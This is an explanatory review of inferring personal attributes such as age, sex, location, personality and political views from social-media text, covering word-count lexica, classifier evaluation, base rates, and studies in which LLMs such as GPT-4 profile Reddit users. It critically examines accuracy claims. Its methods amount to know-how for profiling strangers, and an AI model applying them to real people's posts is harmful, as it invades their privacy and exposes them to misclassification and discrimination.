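# Inferring personal attributes from indirect cues in social-media text: risks and limits

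## What it means to infer an attribute from text

Attribute inference means estimating a writer's personal attributes from their text. A personal attribute is any fact or trait of a person, such as age, sex, home town, income, political leaning, personality, or a health condition. Researchers have worked on the problem for more than twenty years, mostly under the name "author profiling". Early methods counted words. Later ones trained classifiers, which are programs that learn to sort texts from examples people have already labeled. Since about 2023, much of the work has used large language models (LLMs), which are trained to predict text. Anyone can paste a stranger's posts into an LLM and ask for a guess without training the model further.

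An explicit disclosure is a passage in which the writer states an attribute outright, such as "I'm 34 and I live in Leeds", which leaves nothing to infer. An indirect cue is anything in a text that makes an attribute more or less likely without stating it. *Beyond PII* (2025), a study of how users try to protect themselves from LLM inference, distinguishes the two by how well software can remove them: it can find and strike out the name of a city, but it does much worse with a landmark from which a reader could work out the city.

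The distinction is not always clear. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), a study of LLMs and Reddit profiles, gives two versions of a comment by someone who watched the 1969 moon landing with their father. In one version, the writer calls it their only memory from being six years old. The writer never gives a current age, but someone who was six in July 1969 was born in 1962 or 1963. In the other version, the memory comes from first grade, so the reader has to know how old American first-graders are and allow a year or so either way. The researchers rated the first version 2 for difficulty on a five-point scale and the second version 3.

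A workable rule is to ask whether every reader with a calendar would reach the same value. If so, the writer has disclosed it in effect. If the reader must bring a fact about the world, and could be wrong about it, the passage is a cue. (Both comments are inventions, modelled on real ones to protect the people who wrote those. In both, the father collects the child from school, although the landing took place on a Sunday in July. Real people misremember too, and an explicit disclosure can be false.)

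### World knowledge, style and topic

The best-known example of a cue that depends on world knowledge also comes from Staab and colleagues. Given a commuter's complaint about a nasty intersection and always getting stuck there "waiting for a hook turn", GPT-4 answered "Melbourne". In a hook turn, a driver who wants to go right pulls over to the left and waits for the lights to change. Melbourne uses hook turns at some central intersections so that turning cars do not block the trams. The cue is strong but not proof, because cyclists in Denmark and scooter riders at most intersections in Taiwan also have to turn this way.

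Style is how a person writes, whatever the subject. Argamon, Koppel and colleagues found in *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text* that native speakers of Russian, Czech and Bulgarian tend to leave out "the" when they write English, because their own languages have no such word. Speakers of Romance languages often write "o" in place of another vowel, as in "outhor" for "author". Dialect is a similar cue, since a sentence that ends in "leh" suggests the writer is from Singapore. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) write in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that word choice, dialect and proficiency can also reveal social class and education.

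Another cue is topic, or what a person posts about. In the blogs that Argamon and colleagues studied, teenagers used more words about school and moods, writers in their twenties used more about work and going out, and the oldest group used more about family. Such a link between an attribute and a subject is a topical correlation.

Topic cues are plentiful and often accurate, but they are less reliable on text from other sources or about other topics. A fifteen-year-old blogger may write about a daughter in a short story, and a person who mentions Sweden need not be Swedish. *Topics to Avoid* (Kumar, Wintner and colleagues, 2019) describes a native-language classifier that treated mentions of Sweden as evidence that the writer's native language was Swedish. Those mentions were a confound, a feature that correlates with the attribute in one dataset and lets a model score well there without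 tracking the attribute itself. Researchers usually check for confounds with an out-of-domain test, which scores the model on text from a different source or topic than its training data. Statisticians knew about this problem long before social media. To decide whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote twelve disputed *Federalist* papers, Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, discarded words like "war", whose frequency depends on an essay's subject, and relied on words like "upon" and "by".

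Real posts mix style and content. The Singaporean comment in Staab and colleagues' examples is written in dialect, but it also mentions hawker centres and having once been part of Malaysia. Anyone who wants to study style alone has to separate the two deliberately. *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition* (2025) does this by instructing an LLM to rely on spelling, word choice and syntax, and to disregard names, places and cultural references.

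### How cues change the odds

However a cue works, its effect on a guess follows one formula:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% is odds of 3:1. The prior odds are the odds that a person has the attribute before anyone reads the text. The likelihood ratio is how often the cue appears among people with the attribute divided by how often it appears among people without it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, according to *Updating odds*, a University of Dundee primer for forensic scientists. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

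Mosteller and Wallace give an example to show how much the conclusion depends on the reader's starting odds. At the rates they assume for illustration, Madison is about ten times as likely as Hamilton to use the word "also" four times in a 2,000-word essay. After seeing such an essay, a reader who began at even odds should favour Madison by ten to one, but one who began at 999 to 1 for Hamilton should still favour Hamilton by about 100 to 1.

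When cues are independent, their effects on the odds multiply. If an attribute starts at even odds and each of three cues doubles them, the odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, then 4:1, then 8:1, which is a probability of 8/9, or 89%. Several weak cues can therefore support a fairly confident guess, which is why a long posting history reveals much more than one post.

Cues in real text are seldom independent, though. Suppose the attribute is being over thirty and the cues are the words "husband", "daughter" and "nursery". Once a reader has seen "husband", the word "daughter" is less surprising and adds less evidence. If the second and third words each multiply the odds by 1.2 instead of 2, the final odds are about 2.9:1, or 74%. If they add nothing, the odds stay at 2:1, or 67%. Mosteller and Wallace estimated that correcting for having treated their words as independent would reduce the logarithm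 of the odds by only about 9%, but they had picked words with little connection to any subject. Family words in a parent's posts probably overlap much more.

The second example concerns a rare attribute. Suppose that 2% of people have it, that a classifier flags 80% of those who do, and that it also wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. For 1,000 people the counts are:

| | Have the attribute | Do not have it | Total |
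|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 114 people flagged, 16 (14%) have the attribute. Statistics teachers use the same figures in a breast-screening problem, and most people who try it guess far too high, according to *A New Visualization for Probabilistic Situations Containing Two Binary Events*.

The evidence in these two examples is equally strong, because three doublings give a likelihood ratio of 8, and so does 80% divided by 10%. The resulting probabilities, 89% and 14%, differ only because the base rate, the share of the population that has the attribute, gives even odds in one case and odds of 1:49 in the other. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a systematic review, reports likelihood ratios of 6 to 10, so a ratio of 8 is not unrealistically low. With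 ratios in that range, between 11% and 17% of positive predictions would be right at a base rate of 2%, and at most one in a thousand would be right at a base rate of one in 10,000.

Only a very strong cue can overcome a low base rate. If one Reddit user in 200 lived in Melbourne (an invented figure), Melbourne users would have to be about 2,000 times as likely as others to complain about hook turns for such a complaint to bring the odds that its writer lives there to ten to one. They may well be, but very few cues are that strong.

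### How researchers score the guesses

Accuracy, the share of guesses that are right, means little without the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. Argamon and colleagues sorted bloggers into three age bands. Their best classifier was 77.7% accurate, compared with a baseline of 42.7%, the share of bloggers in the largest band. For rare attributes, a classifier can score below the baseline. The classifier in the table above is right about 898 people in 1,000, or almost 90%, but a program that always answered "no" would score 98%.

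When an attribute has many possible values, such as city or occupation, researchers often let a model name several candidates. Top-3 accuracy is the share of cases in which the right answer is among the model's first three guesses. This is a fair measure for cities, since an investigator can check three. It is useless for an attribute with only two values, because two guesses cover both, and including such attributes in an average with harder ones inflates it.

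For attributes on a numerical scale, such as age in years or personality scores, researchers usually measure accuracy by the correlation between predicted and actual values. Correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. Its square is the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for, so a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to only 16%. Correlation also ignores constant error, so guesses that are all exactly ten years too high still correlate perfectly with people's actual ages.

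Many classifiers produce a score, which requires a cut-off to turn into a yes or no. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all cut-offs. The curve plots the share of people with the attribute who are correctly flagged against the share of people without it who are wrongly flagged, as the cut-off moves. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the attribute scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on the base rate, which helps when comparing studies but hides the problem shown in the table. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead when positive cases are rare, and that precision and recall are the better guide.

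Precision is the share of positive guesses that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that the classifier finds. In the table, precision is 14% and recall is 80%. A stricter cut-off usually raises precision and lowers recall. Precision also depends on the share of true cases in the test set, and researchers often build test sets that are half positive and half negative. *A Comprehensive Review of Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Major Mental and Neurological Disorders* calculates this effect for a classifier that finds 90% of cases and correctly rules out 95% of everyone else. Its precision is 95% on a balanced set of posts, but 15% among people of whom 1% have the condition.

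### Recall of training data, and deanonymization

An LLM can also produce a personal fact because the fact was in its training text. The person concerned may find this as intrusive as an inference, but Weidinger and colleagues point out that the two have entirely different causes. A leak happens because the model stores some of its training data, and better curation of that data would reduce it. An inference relies on patterns in what other people have written, so it can succeed even if the training data contained nothing about the individual. Staab and colleagues add that memorization can expose only what was in the training data, whereas inference works on any text given to the model, which can include a comment typed five minutes ago.

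Deanonymization means linking a pseudonymous account to a real person, or to another account of the same person. It yields an identity, whereas attribute inference yields a category that many people share. PAN's *Author Profiling 2017* (2017), the task description for a yearly competition, likewise distinguishes studying one author's style from telling classes of authors apart. The two tasks also start from different material. Mosteller and Wallace had two candidates and plenty of undisputed writing by both. Profiling needs no candidates, which is why Argamon and colleagues recommend it to police who have too few suspects or too many. Inferred attributes can still shorten a list of candidates, so profiling may help with deanonymization.

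### Who wants the guesses, and who supplies the answers

Besides the police, Argamon and colleagues had in mind companies that want to know what sort of people like their products. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), which inferred sensitive traits from Reddit comments with fairly simple models, mentions personalization and marketing, and lists as a concern large-scale profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about people. Weidinger and colleagues name employers and government surveillance agencies, and note that people a system gets wrong can suffer discrimination just as those it gets right can. In the table above, these two groups number 98 and 16 people, respectively. Sometimes a model infers attributes without being asked. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with models whose answers change in response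 to cues that users never stated as facts about themselves.

All the measures above also assume that the right answers are known. Researchers call these answers the ground truth, though Weidinger and colleagues observe that this is typically just an annotated dataset. The answers may come from the writers themselves. The bloggers in Argamon and colleagues' study reported their own ages, and the students whose essays were used to study personality filled in a questionnaire. Answers may also come from records, such as a medical file, or from readers who judge the posts. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) distinguishes personality recognition, which aims to predict what people report about themselves, from personality perception, which aims to predict how observers judge them. A person can be anxious without seeming so, and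 a model may do well at one task and badly at the other.

Staab and colleagues labelled their Reddit profiles themselves, by reading the comments. One of their sample comments is by a Swiss student who had to do "RS" before university. RS is army recruit school, which is compulsory for Swiss men and voluntary for women, so the writer was labelled "male". That is very probably correct, but the labeller inferred it from an indirect cue without asking the writer. A model that answers "male" is scored as correct for making the same inference.

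## Word counts and classifiers trained on labelled posts

Before LLMs, anyone who wanted to guess strangers' ages from their posts first needed posts by many people whose ages they knew. Researchers then counted the words in those posts and looked for counts that rose or fell with age. These methods are now mostly obsolete for making guesses, but they are simple enough to work through by hand, and researchers still use similar ones.

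### Fixed dictionaries

The best-known tool is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which uses a dictionary of common words that human judges have sorted into categories. The 2007 version has 64 categories, ranging from articles and past-tense verbs to family, anger and the body. LIWC calculates the percentage of a person's words that belong to each category, so someone who writes 2,000 words, 30 of them on the anger list, scores 1.5% for anger. Researchers then test whether that percentage is related to age, sex or scores on a personality questionnaire. The questionnaire usually measures the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness, and neuroticism, which is a tendency towards anxiety and low mood.

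In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (2013), Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues applied LIWC to the Facebook status updates of about 75,000 volunteers. Men, older people and people high in openness used articles such as "the" and "a" more often. Men, young people, and people high in neuroticism or low in agreeableness used anger words more often. Most of these results agreed with earlier, much smaller studies, but about half of the correlations for openness were in the opposite direction from those in a study of several hundred bloggers.

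A dictionary ignores context, so a word like "crude" may count as negative even in a report about crude oil. It also captures only what its compilers thought to include. LIWC has social categories but none for parties, and talking about parties was one of the clearest signs of extraversion. But a fixed list works with small samples and lets researchers compare studies directly.

### Letting the posts supply the words

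The alternative, which Schwartz and colleagues call open-vocabulary analysis, does not start with a word list. Their volunteers had used a Facebook application that offered personality questionnaires, had agreed to share their updates, and had each written at least 1,000 words. Their average age was 23, and 62% were women.

The software splits the updates into words and emoticons, and collects phrases of two or three words that occur together more often than expected by chance. It keeps those that at least 1% of the people used, which left 24,530 words and phrases. It also groups words that tend to appear in the same updates into 2,000 topics, such as the days of the week, without a human defining the topics. For each word, phrase and topic, a regression then estimates how strongly its use is associated with a trait among people of the same age and sex. Testing 20,000 words at the usual strict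 threshold of 0.001 would produce about 20 false positives by chance, so the researchers divided the threshold by the number of tests.

Many of the results are unsurprising. Teenagers wrote about homework, 19- to 22-year-olds about the semester, and people in their later twenties about work. Others are harder to predict. Introverts mentioned anime and manga more than extraverts did, and people high in neuroticism wrote "sick of" as well as "sick". Men tended to write "my wife" or "my girlfriend", whereas women put a greater variety of words before "husband" or "boyfriend". The researchers suspect this is partly because men talk less about other people's partners.

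The method needs data from many people. When Schwartz and colleagues repeated their comparison of men and women on random subsets, they found no significant correlations with 50 people, 7 with 500, 1,489 with 5,000, and 13,152 with 50,000.

Most of those thousands of significant words are very weak cues, though. With 75,000 people, a correlation of about 0.02 is enough to pass even the corrected threshold. Its square is 0.0004, so such a word accounts for 0.04% of the variation between people. The correlation would very probably appear again in a similar sample, but the word is nearly useless for guessing anything about one writer unless it is combined with many others.

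### Weighted lexica, with a worked example

A weighted lexicon does the combining. Sap, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Developing Age and Gender Predictive Lexica over Social Media*, built one for age and one for sex, mainly from the same pool of Facebook volunteers. Each word has a weight, and the score is

score = intercept + sum over all words of (weight × relative frequency)

where the relative frequency is the number of times the person used the word divided by all the words they wrote. The intercept is a constant that puts the total on the right scale. In the age lexicon, the score is the predicted age in years. In the other, only the sign matters: WWBP's *Lexica*, the download page for these word lists, tells users to read a positive score as female and a negative one as male.

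Here is an age lexicon of four words, with invented weights and an intercept of 24. Writer A has posted 1,000 words and writer B 2,000.

| Word | Weight | A's uses | Effect on A's score | B's uses | Effect on B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| homework | −600 | 5 | −3.0 | 2 | −0.6 |
| lol | −200 | 20 | −4.0 | 4 | −0.4 |
| daughter | +800 | 0 | 0 | 10 | +4.0 |
| mortgage | +1,500 | 0 | 0 | 4 | +3.0 |
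| Intercept | | | 24.0 | | 24.0 |
| Predicted age | | | 17.0 | | 30.0 |

B's two mentions of homework presumably refer to the daughter's. The lexicon scores the word the same way whoever the homework belongs to, so the mentions lower B's estimated age by 0.6 of a year. The other words outweigh this error.

The real weights come from fitting all the words together. Sap and colleagues point out that someone who often mentions "hair" is also likely to mention "brushing" and "cut", so weighing each word separately would count the same evidence several times. Joint fitting partly solves the problem of overlapping cues, such as "husband" and "daughter". It does not help with a word like "fiancé", whose use peaks in the twenties, because a single weight can only raise or lower the estimated age.

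Short texts are a bigger problem. The average status update in the Facebook data was 20 words long. If one such update contains "homework" once, the word's relative frequency is 0.05, its effect is −30, and the toy lexicon puts the writer's age at minus six. The real lexicon has thousands of words and smaller swings, but its estimates also get worse as texts get shorter. With all of a person's messages (about 205 on average), predicted age correlated with actual age at 0.83, and the guess about sex was right for 92% of people. The figures were 0.69 and 80% with 20 messages, 0.45 and 64% with five, and 0.16 and 55% with one. Women made up 62% of that test group, so always guessing "female" would have been more accurate than predicting sex from one message.

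The lexicon was also less accurate outside Facebook. Its age estimates for Facebook users were off by 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years when everyone was assigned the average age. For bloggers, the Facebook-trained version was off by 5.8 years, barely better than the 6.1 from assigning everyone the average. Its estimates still correlated with the bloggers' ages at 0.71, so the correlation alone would suggest that it worked quite well. Its accuracy on sex fell from 92% on Facebook to 86% on Twitter and 77% on blogs.

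### Averages and individuals

Schwartz and colleagues also used the volunteers' language to predict personal attributes, training models on three quarters of the volunteers and testing them on the rest. The table compares models that used only LIWC categories with models that used words, phrases and topics.

| Attribute | LIWC | Words, phrases and topics |
|---|---|---|
| Sex (accuracy) | 78.4% | 91.9% |
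| Age (correlation) | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Openness (correlation) | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Extraversion (correlation) | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Conscientiousness (correlation) | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Agreeableness (correlation) | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Neuroticism (correlation) | 0.21 | 0.31 |

Classifiers infer sex and age much more accurately than personality. If predictions correlate with the true values at *r*, their typical error is √(1 − *r*²) times the error from guessing the average for everyone. For age, where *r* is 0.84, the error falls by 46%. For the five personality traits, it falls by between 5% and 9%, after the software has read an average of 4,000 words by each person.

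A correlation also implies how often a guess would fall on the correct side of the average. If both the scores and the guesses follow a normal curve, that rate is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, which gives 60% to 64% for these traits, compared with 50% by chance. Press reports sometimes use a conversion that gives higher rates. PsyPost's *AI is surprisingly good at predicting narcissism based on LinkedIn profiles* turns correlations of 0.35 and 0.41 into success rates of 67.5% and 70.5%, which equal 50% plus half the correlation. On a normal curve, the rates would be about 61% and 63%.

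Schwartz and colleagues note that their best correlation is slightly above the ceiling that psychologists usually quote for predicting personality from any behaviour. That is a good reason to think the software extracts most of the available information about personality, but it can still wrongly rate a job applicant as neurotic. The researchers also warn about studies that report much higher accuracy by sorting people into "high" and "low" and discarding everyone in the middle. Nobody can use such a classifier on strangers without first knowing which of them belong in the middle.

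The finding that introverts mention anime more often is well supported, and a psychologist can build on it, but we can't reliably infer that a particular person is an introvert because they mention anime. With enough posts, guesses about an individual's sex, and to a lesser extent age, can be good, but the guess about sex was still wrong for about one person in twelve.

### Word sequences and the PAN contests

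Besides single words and short phrases, classifiers can use character n-grams, which are runs of *n* letters or symbols, such as "ing" or "!!!". These capture spelling, word endings and punctuation that a word list would miss. A common design counts each writer's word and character n-grams and gives extra weight to those that are frequent in that writer's posts but rare in other people's. A support vector machine, a standard learning algorithm, then finds the boundary that best separates groups in the training data, such as men and women, and labels new writers by which side they fall on. *N-GrAM* (2017) describes an entry of this general type for PAN, a yearly text forensics competition.

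PAN began running author-profiling tasks in 2013. All the teams worked on the same posts with the same labels, so their methods could be compared fairly. The early tasks covered age, sex and personality. *Including Dialects and Language Varieties in Author Profiling* (Dinu, 2017) reports that the organisers added regional varieties of English, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic in 2017.

The PAN data were also uneven. The 2014 English set, described in *A Comparative Analysis of Distributional Term Representations for Author Profiling* (2019), had 7,746 profiles from social media and 4,160 from hotel reviews, but only 306 from Twitter and 147 from blogs. Each part had equal numbers of men and women, but the five age bands differed greatly in size. In 2016 the organisers found ages by matching Twitter accounts to LinkedIn profiles. Where a profile gave no birth date, they estimated one from the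 year the person began a degree, as *Ensemble Maximum Entropy Classification and Linear Regression for Author Age Prediction* (2016) explains. This method makes anyone who started university at 30 look far too young, and it leaves out people who have no LinkedIn profile. Of the 428 users in that paper's copy of the data, 182 were between 35 and 49 and only six were 65 or over, so a classifier that got all six wrong would lose just 1.4 percentage points of accuracy.

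The 2018 task was to infer only users' sex. Its training set had 100 tweets from each of 3,000 Twitter users, half of them men and half women. Staab and colleagues later gave GPT-4 a sample of this data without training it on any of it.

### Outspoken users and ordinary ones

*Beyond Binary Labels* (Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues, 2017) lists earlier research on inferring age, sex, location, personality, mental illness, occupation and income, with the occupation and income studies dating from 2015. Predicting political views seemed to be the most successful, with reported accuracies of up to 95%.

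Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, showed that much of this success came from the choice of users. Earlier studies had taken their Republicans and Democrats from politicians, directories of political accounts, and people who stated their political affiliation in their profile. Such people are easy to label but also unusually easy to classify. Cohen and Ruths trained and tested the same kind of classifier, a support vector machine, on three separate groups. The baselines in the last column are calculated from the size of the larger party in each group.

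| Twitter users | Number | Accuracy | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governors, senators and representatives | 397 | 91% | 51% |
| People who name their side in their profile | 1,837 | 84% | 53% |
| Ordinary users who sometimes mention politics | 262 | 68% | 60% |

The result is usually described as a fall in accuracy from over 90% to under 70% (the paper's abstract gives the last figure as 65%). It looks worse when compared with a baseline, since for ordinary users the classifier was about eight points more accurate than a program that always answers "Democrat".

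The reason is that ordinary Republicans and Democrats used few words that a classifier could use to tell them apart. "#obamacare" was the fifth most common hashtag among the politicians, the 128th among the self-declared partisans, and the 4,113th among ordinary users. The topics that the software associated with Republicans and with Democrats overlapped by 37% among politicians and by 61% among ordinary users.

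Even the 68% may be too high. Cohen and Ruths started with 10,000 random American users. To label them, they picked out up to ten tweets per user with politically neutral hashtags used by both parties, and paid five people to read the tweets. They kept a user only if at least three readers agreed on a party, which left about 3% of the 10,000. The other 97% either wrote nothing usable about politics or left the readers undecided, and are surely harder to classify.

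Classifiers also did badly when Cohen and Ruths trained them on one group and tested them on another, scoring between 54% and 72%. In the text of the paper, they describe this as worse than random guessing and give a figure of 11% for one combination, but no figure in their table of results is that low. Even on the table's figures, a company that trains a classifier on politicians because their party is public knowledge cannot assume that it will work on the company's customers.

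The group of ordinary users was small, and a classifier with more examples might do better, but 397 politicians were enough for 91% accuracy. Cohen and Ruths suggest looking at whom a user follows, which may well work but is no longer inference from what the person wrote. Sap and colleagues' results for sex show that poor transfer can be partly fixed with labelled data from the right population. Their Facebook lexicon correctly classified 77% of bloggers, and a lexicon trained on Facebook, blogs and Twitter together correctly classified 82%, almost as good as one trained on blogs alone. Such data are easy to get for sex and age, but not for the politics of people who rarely discuss politics.

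The objection applies less to Schwartz and colleagues, who did not choose their volunteers for being outspoken about anything. But those volunteers were young, had each written at least 1,000 words, and had chosen to take a personality quiz.

### Two studies from 2026

*Hidden Signals in Language* replaces word counts with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researchers computed embeddings for over a million Reddit comments and trained two simple, old types of classifier on them, logistic regression and decision trees. The labels came from users' statements about themselves, including their type on the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into one of two categories on each of four scales.

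The paper measures success by how much the macro F1 score exceeds the score from always guessing the most common answer. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro F1 averages it over the two possible answers. The average gain was 0.254 for sex, 0.248 for being from the United States and 0.242 for being under 25. It was between 0.204 and 0.226 for the four personality scales.

These gains seem larger than they are because the baseline can score worse than a coin toss. If half of the comments are by women, a program that always answers "woman" has an F1 of 0.67 for women and 0 for men, so its macro F1 is 0.33. A coin toss would score about 0.50, a gain of 0.17. The classifier for sex gained 0.254, which brings it to 0.59, somewhat better than a coin toss. On the same assumption, the best result in the study, for being under 25 in a forum about bipolar disorder, is about 0.78.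 The weakest, a gain of 0.02 for the "thinking" scale in a forum for transgender men, is worse than a coin toss. These figures would differ for unevenly divided samples, and the researchers could not balance every sample.

The results also call for caution because the researchers first searched for promising combinations of forum and trait and reported only those. They called even the weakest of these the "worst of the best". The paper does not explain how they separated training comments from test comments. If the same people wrote both, a classifier can score well by recognising the person. Some comments also contained explicit disclosures such as "I'm a single male". Still, one would expect a modest result from such short texts, since Sap and colleagues' lexicon did no better with a single message.

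The other study, *Comparing machine learning methods for predicting dark triad personality traits* (Leberecht, Nedderhoff and colleagues, *Journal of Research in Personality*), covers the three traits psychologists call the "Dark Triad": narcissism, Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate and deceive) and psychopathy. The details here come from *AI Can Tell If You're a Psychopath or Narcissist* (StudyFinds, 2026). The researchers used the 15 latest Facebook updates and the answers to three questionnaires from each of 266 people on a website for paid online tasks. They reduced each person's data to 144 numbers, mostly counts of different kinds of words, and compared seven algorithms. Random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, came closest to the questionnaire scores for all three traits.

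The headline does not follow from this. The study ranks algorithms by their error, and the researchers caution that the error figures are meaningful only relative to one another, so the best of the seven methods may still be poor. The 144 numbers also included each person's age and sex. These two mattered more than the words did for Machiavellianism, and about as much for narcissism, so part of the prediction came from facts the researchers already had. The sample is also tiny by the standards of Schwartz and colleagues, who found only seven significant differences between the sexes with 500 people.

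Earlier studies of these traits made stronger claims. In *The dark side of Facebook*, Garcia and Sikström reported that the updates of 304 people predicted psychopathy and narcissism. Preoţiuc-Pietro, Carpenter and colleagues claimed "reliable accuracy" in predicting these traits on Twitter. *Does Facebook activity reveal your dark side?* linked Machiavellianism in 130 people to negative emotion and to words like "I".

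By contrast, *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (2025) found no link between Reddit users' dark traits and either the toxicity or the language of their comments, according to Hedrih (2026) in *The link between dark personality traits and online toxicity is more nuanced*. However, users with stronger dark traits were more likely to report behaving badly online. One possible explanation is that the questionnaires on traits and online behaviour both measure how willing people are to speak ill of themselves.

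## Language models tested against human readers' guesses

LLMs can guess personal attributes without learning from labelled posts, but researchers still need correct answers to measure the LLMs' accuracy. Staab and colleagues found no dataset that covered more than a few attributes, so they made one by reading strangers' Reddit comments and recording what they could infer about each person. They then asked nine LLMs to do the same.

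### Where the answers came from

The researchers started from over a billion comments, posted between 2012 and early 2016, and kept those from 381 forums where people seemed likely to reveal personal attributes. To choose the forums, they asked GPT-4 which ones people with a given attribute use most, told it to keep only high-confidence answers, and then pruned the list by hand. Many of the forums are for cities or countries. Others include r/breastfeeding, r/beards, r/teenagers, r/GradSchool and r/divorce. Filtering by forum left about 50 million comments by 1.6 million users. The finished dataset, PersonalReddit, has 5,814 comments by 520 of these users, or about 11 each.

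Two of the researchers spent a combined 112 hours reading the profiles. They looked for age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status, and produced 1,184 labels. They could see which forum each comment came from, and their software added hints, such as "Location: Houston" for anyone who had posted in the Houston forum. They rated each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were, and again for how hard it was to infer. The examples below come from their labelling guidelines.

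| Hardness | What the reader needs | Example | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing beyond the text | "I am 19 years old" | 311 |
| 2 | One easy step | A mention of "my wife" and a second child due in April | 561 |
| 3 | Some reasoning or general knowledge | Finishing high school five years ago, so aged 20 to 23 | 223 |
| 4 | A web search | Eating ice at a named spot, which a search places in Guelph, Ontario | 66 |
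| 5 | A web search and considerable reasoning | A street corner, plus the date when cannabis became legal, which together point to Portland | 23 |

Level 5 labels can be unreliable even when the reasoning behind them is clever. One sample comment, labeled "Athens", describes how people "here" baptize babies. The writer also recalls hearing that their mother pushed them around ancient ruins, half of which are now in the British Museum. The word "here" suggests that the writer still lives in Greece, but the ruins only show where the writer was as a baby.

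### How the models did

Each model received a prompt that described it as an expert investigator playing a guessing game. The prompt included one user's dated comments, along with instructions to reason step by step and give three guesses for each attribute. It left out the forum names, and the models could not search the web. A guess at an exact age counted as right if it was within five years of the label. A correct but vaguer answer, such as "Ohio" for someone in Cleveland, did not count.

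The researchers scored only the 1,066 labels they rated at least 3 for certainty. GPT-4's first guess matched the label in 85.5% of cases, and one of its three guesses did in 95.2%. The first guess matched in 51% of cases for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 and in 66% for the largest.

| Attribute | Labels scored | GPT-4's first guess right |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
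| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

Sex strongly affects the average because it makes up a quarter of the labels. Without it, first-guess accuracy is 81.2%. Sex and relationship status, which has only four possible values, also inflate the top-3 figure. GPT-4 was least accurate on income, partly because it tended to answer "low income" where the reader had put "no income". With two guesses, its accuracy rose to 87%.

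GPT-4 does not seem to have recognized the comments from its training data. When the researchers gave most of the models the first part of 720 longer comments and asked for the rest, the close matches were two well-known jokes, thirteen web addresses and a few other items that appear all over the internet. (They could not run this check on Anthropic's models.)

Google's models refused 10.7% of the prompts, often when the comments touched on topics such as domestic violence. Anthropic's refused 2.8%, and the other models refused none.

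### What agreement with a reader shows

None of the 520 users confirmed the labels, so the scoring counted GPT-4 as correct when it repeated a reader's mistake and as wrong when it avoided one. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful readers who didn't know the users. It would equal how often GPT-4's guesses were true only if those readers made no mistakes.

The choice of material also helped, because people who post in a city's forum tend to mention the city, and hiding the name r/breastfeeding from the model does not hide what the comments are about. Under the guidelines, the readers were to collect profiles that contain personal information, but the paper does not give the number of profiles they discarded because they found none.

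Even in the profiles they kept, the readers left most of the attributes blank. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible answers, and the scored labels cover 1,066 of them, or 26%. GPT-4's accuracy therefore applies only to the quarter of cases in which a reader had already inferred the attribute and felt fairly sure. Nobody scored guesses about the rest, such as the income of someone who never mentions work or money. An employer who ran the same prompt on job applicants would get three guesses at everyone's income, with no reader to identify which guesses were credible.

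Dropping the uncertain labels removed mostly hard cases. Of the 118 labels dropped, 80 were at levels 3 to 5. They made up a quarter of all labels at those levels, compared with 4% at levels 1 and 2. The researchers probably had no better option, since a label that its own author doubts is a poor test. But the score therefore provides little evidence about performance on ambiguous cases.

A more obvious complaint is that 311 of the 1,184 labels (26%) are at level 1, where the writer states the attribute more or less outright. One sample comment includes the words "now I have a Masters degree in my pocket". By the definitions used here, these are explicit disclosures, and finding them is search rather than inference. However, the easy cases do not inflate the headline score much. For the five attributes in the paper's anonymizer test, GPT-4 got 81% of all labels right and 79% of those at levels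 3 to 5.

Other evidence also supports the researchers. Two readers independently labelled about a quarter of the dataset, and where both felt fairly certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels (90%). Only seven of the 24 disagreements were serious, such as "single" against "in a relationship". GPT-4's first guess was right for 92.7% of the 222 agreed labels, so some of its apparent errors were probably the reader's. GPT-4 also had less information than the readers. They had marked 51 labels as impossible to work out without the forum name, but GPT-4 got many of them right from the text alone.

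Agreement between readers doesn't prove that they are right, since two people can share a stereotype. The 90% agreement figure also leaves out cases where one reader was sure and the other saw nothing. A side test is more persuasive because the PAN contest supplied the answers. GPT-4 correctly guessed the sex of 1,715 of 1,900 Twitter users (90%) from the 2018 task, while the best contest entry had reached 82%. The comparison is rough because the sample came from the contest's training data, not its test set. Still, it suggests that GPT-4's skill at guessing sex doesn't just reflect how Staab and colleagues labelled their Reddit data.

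### Time and money

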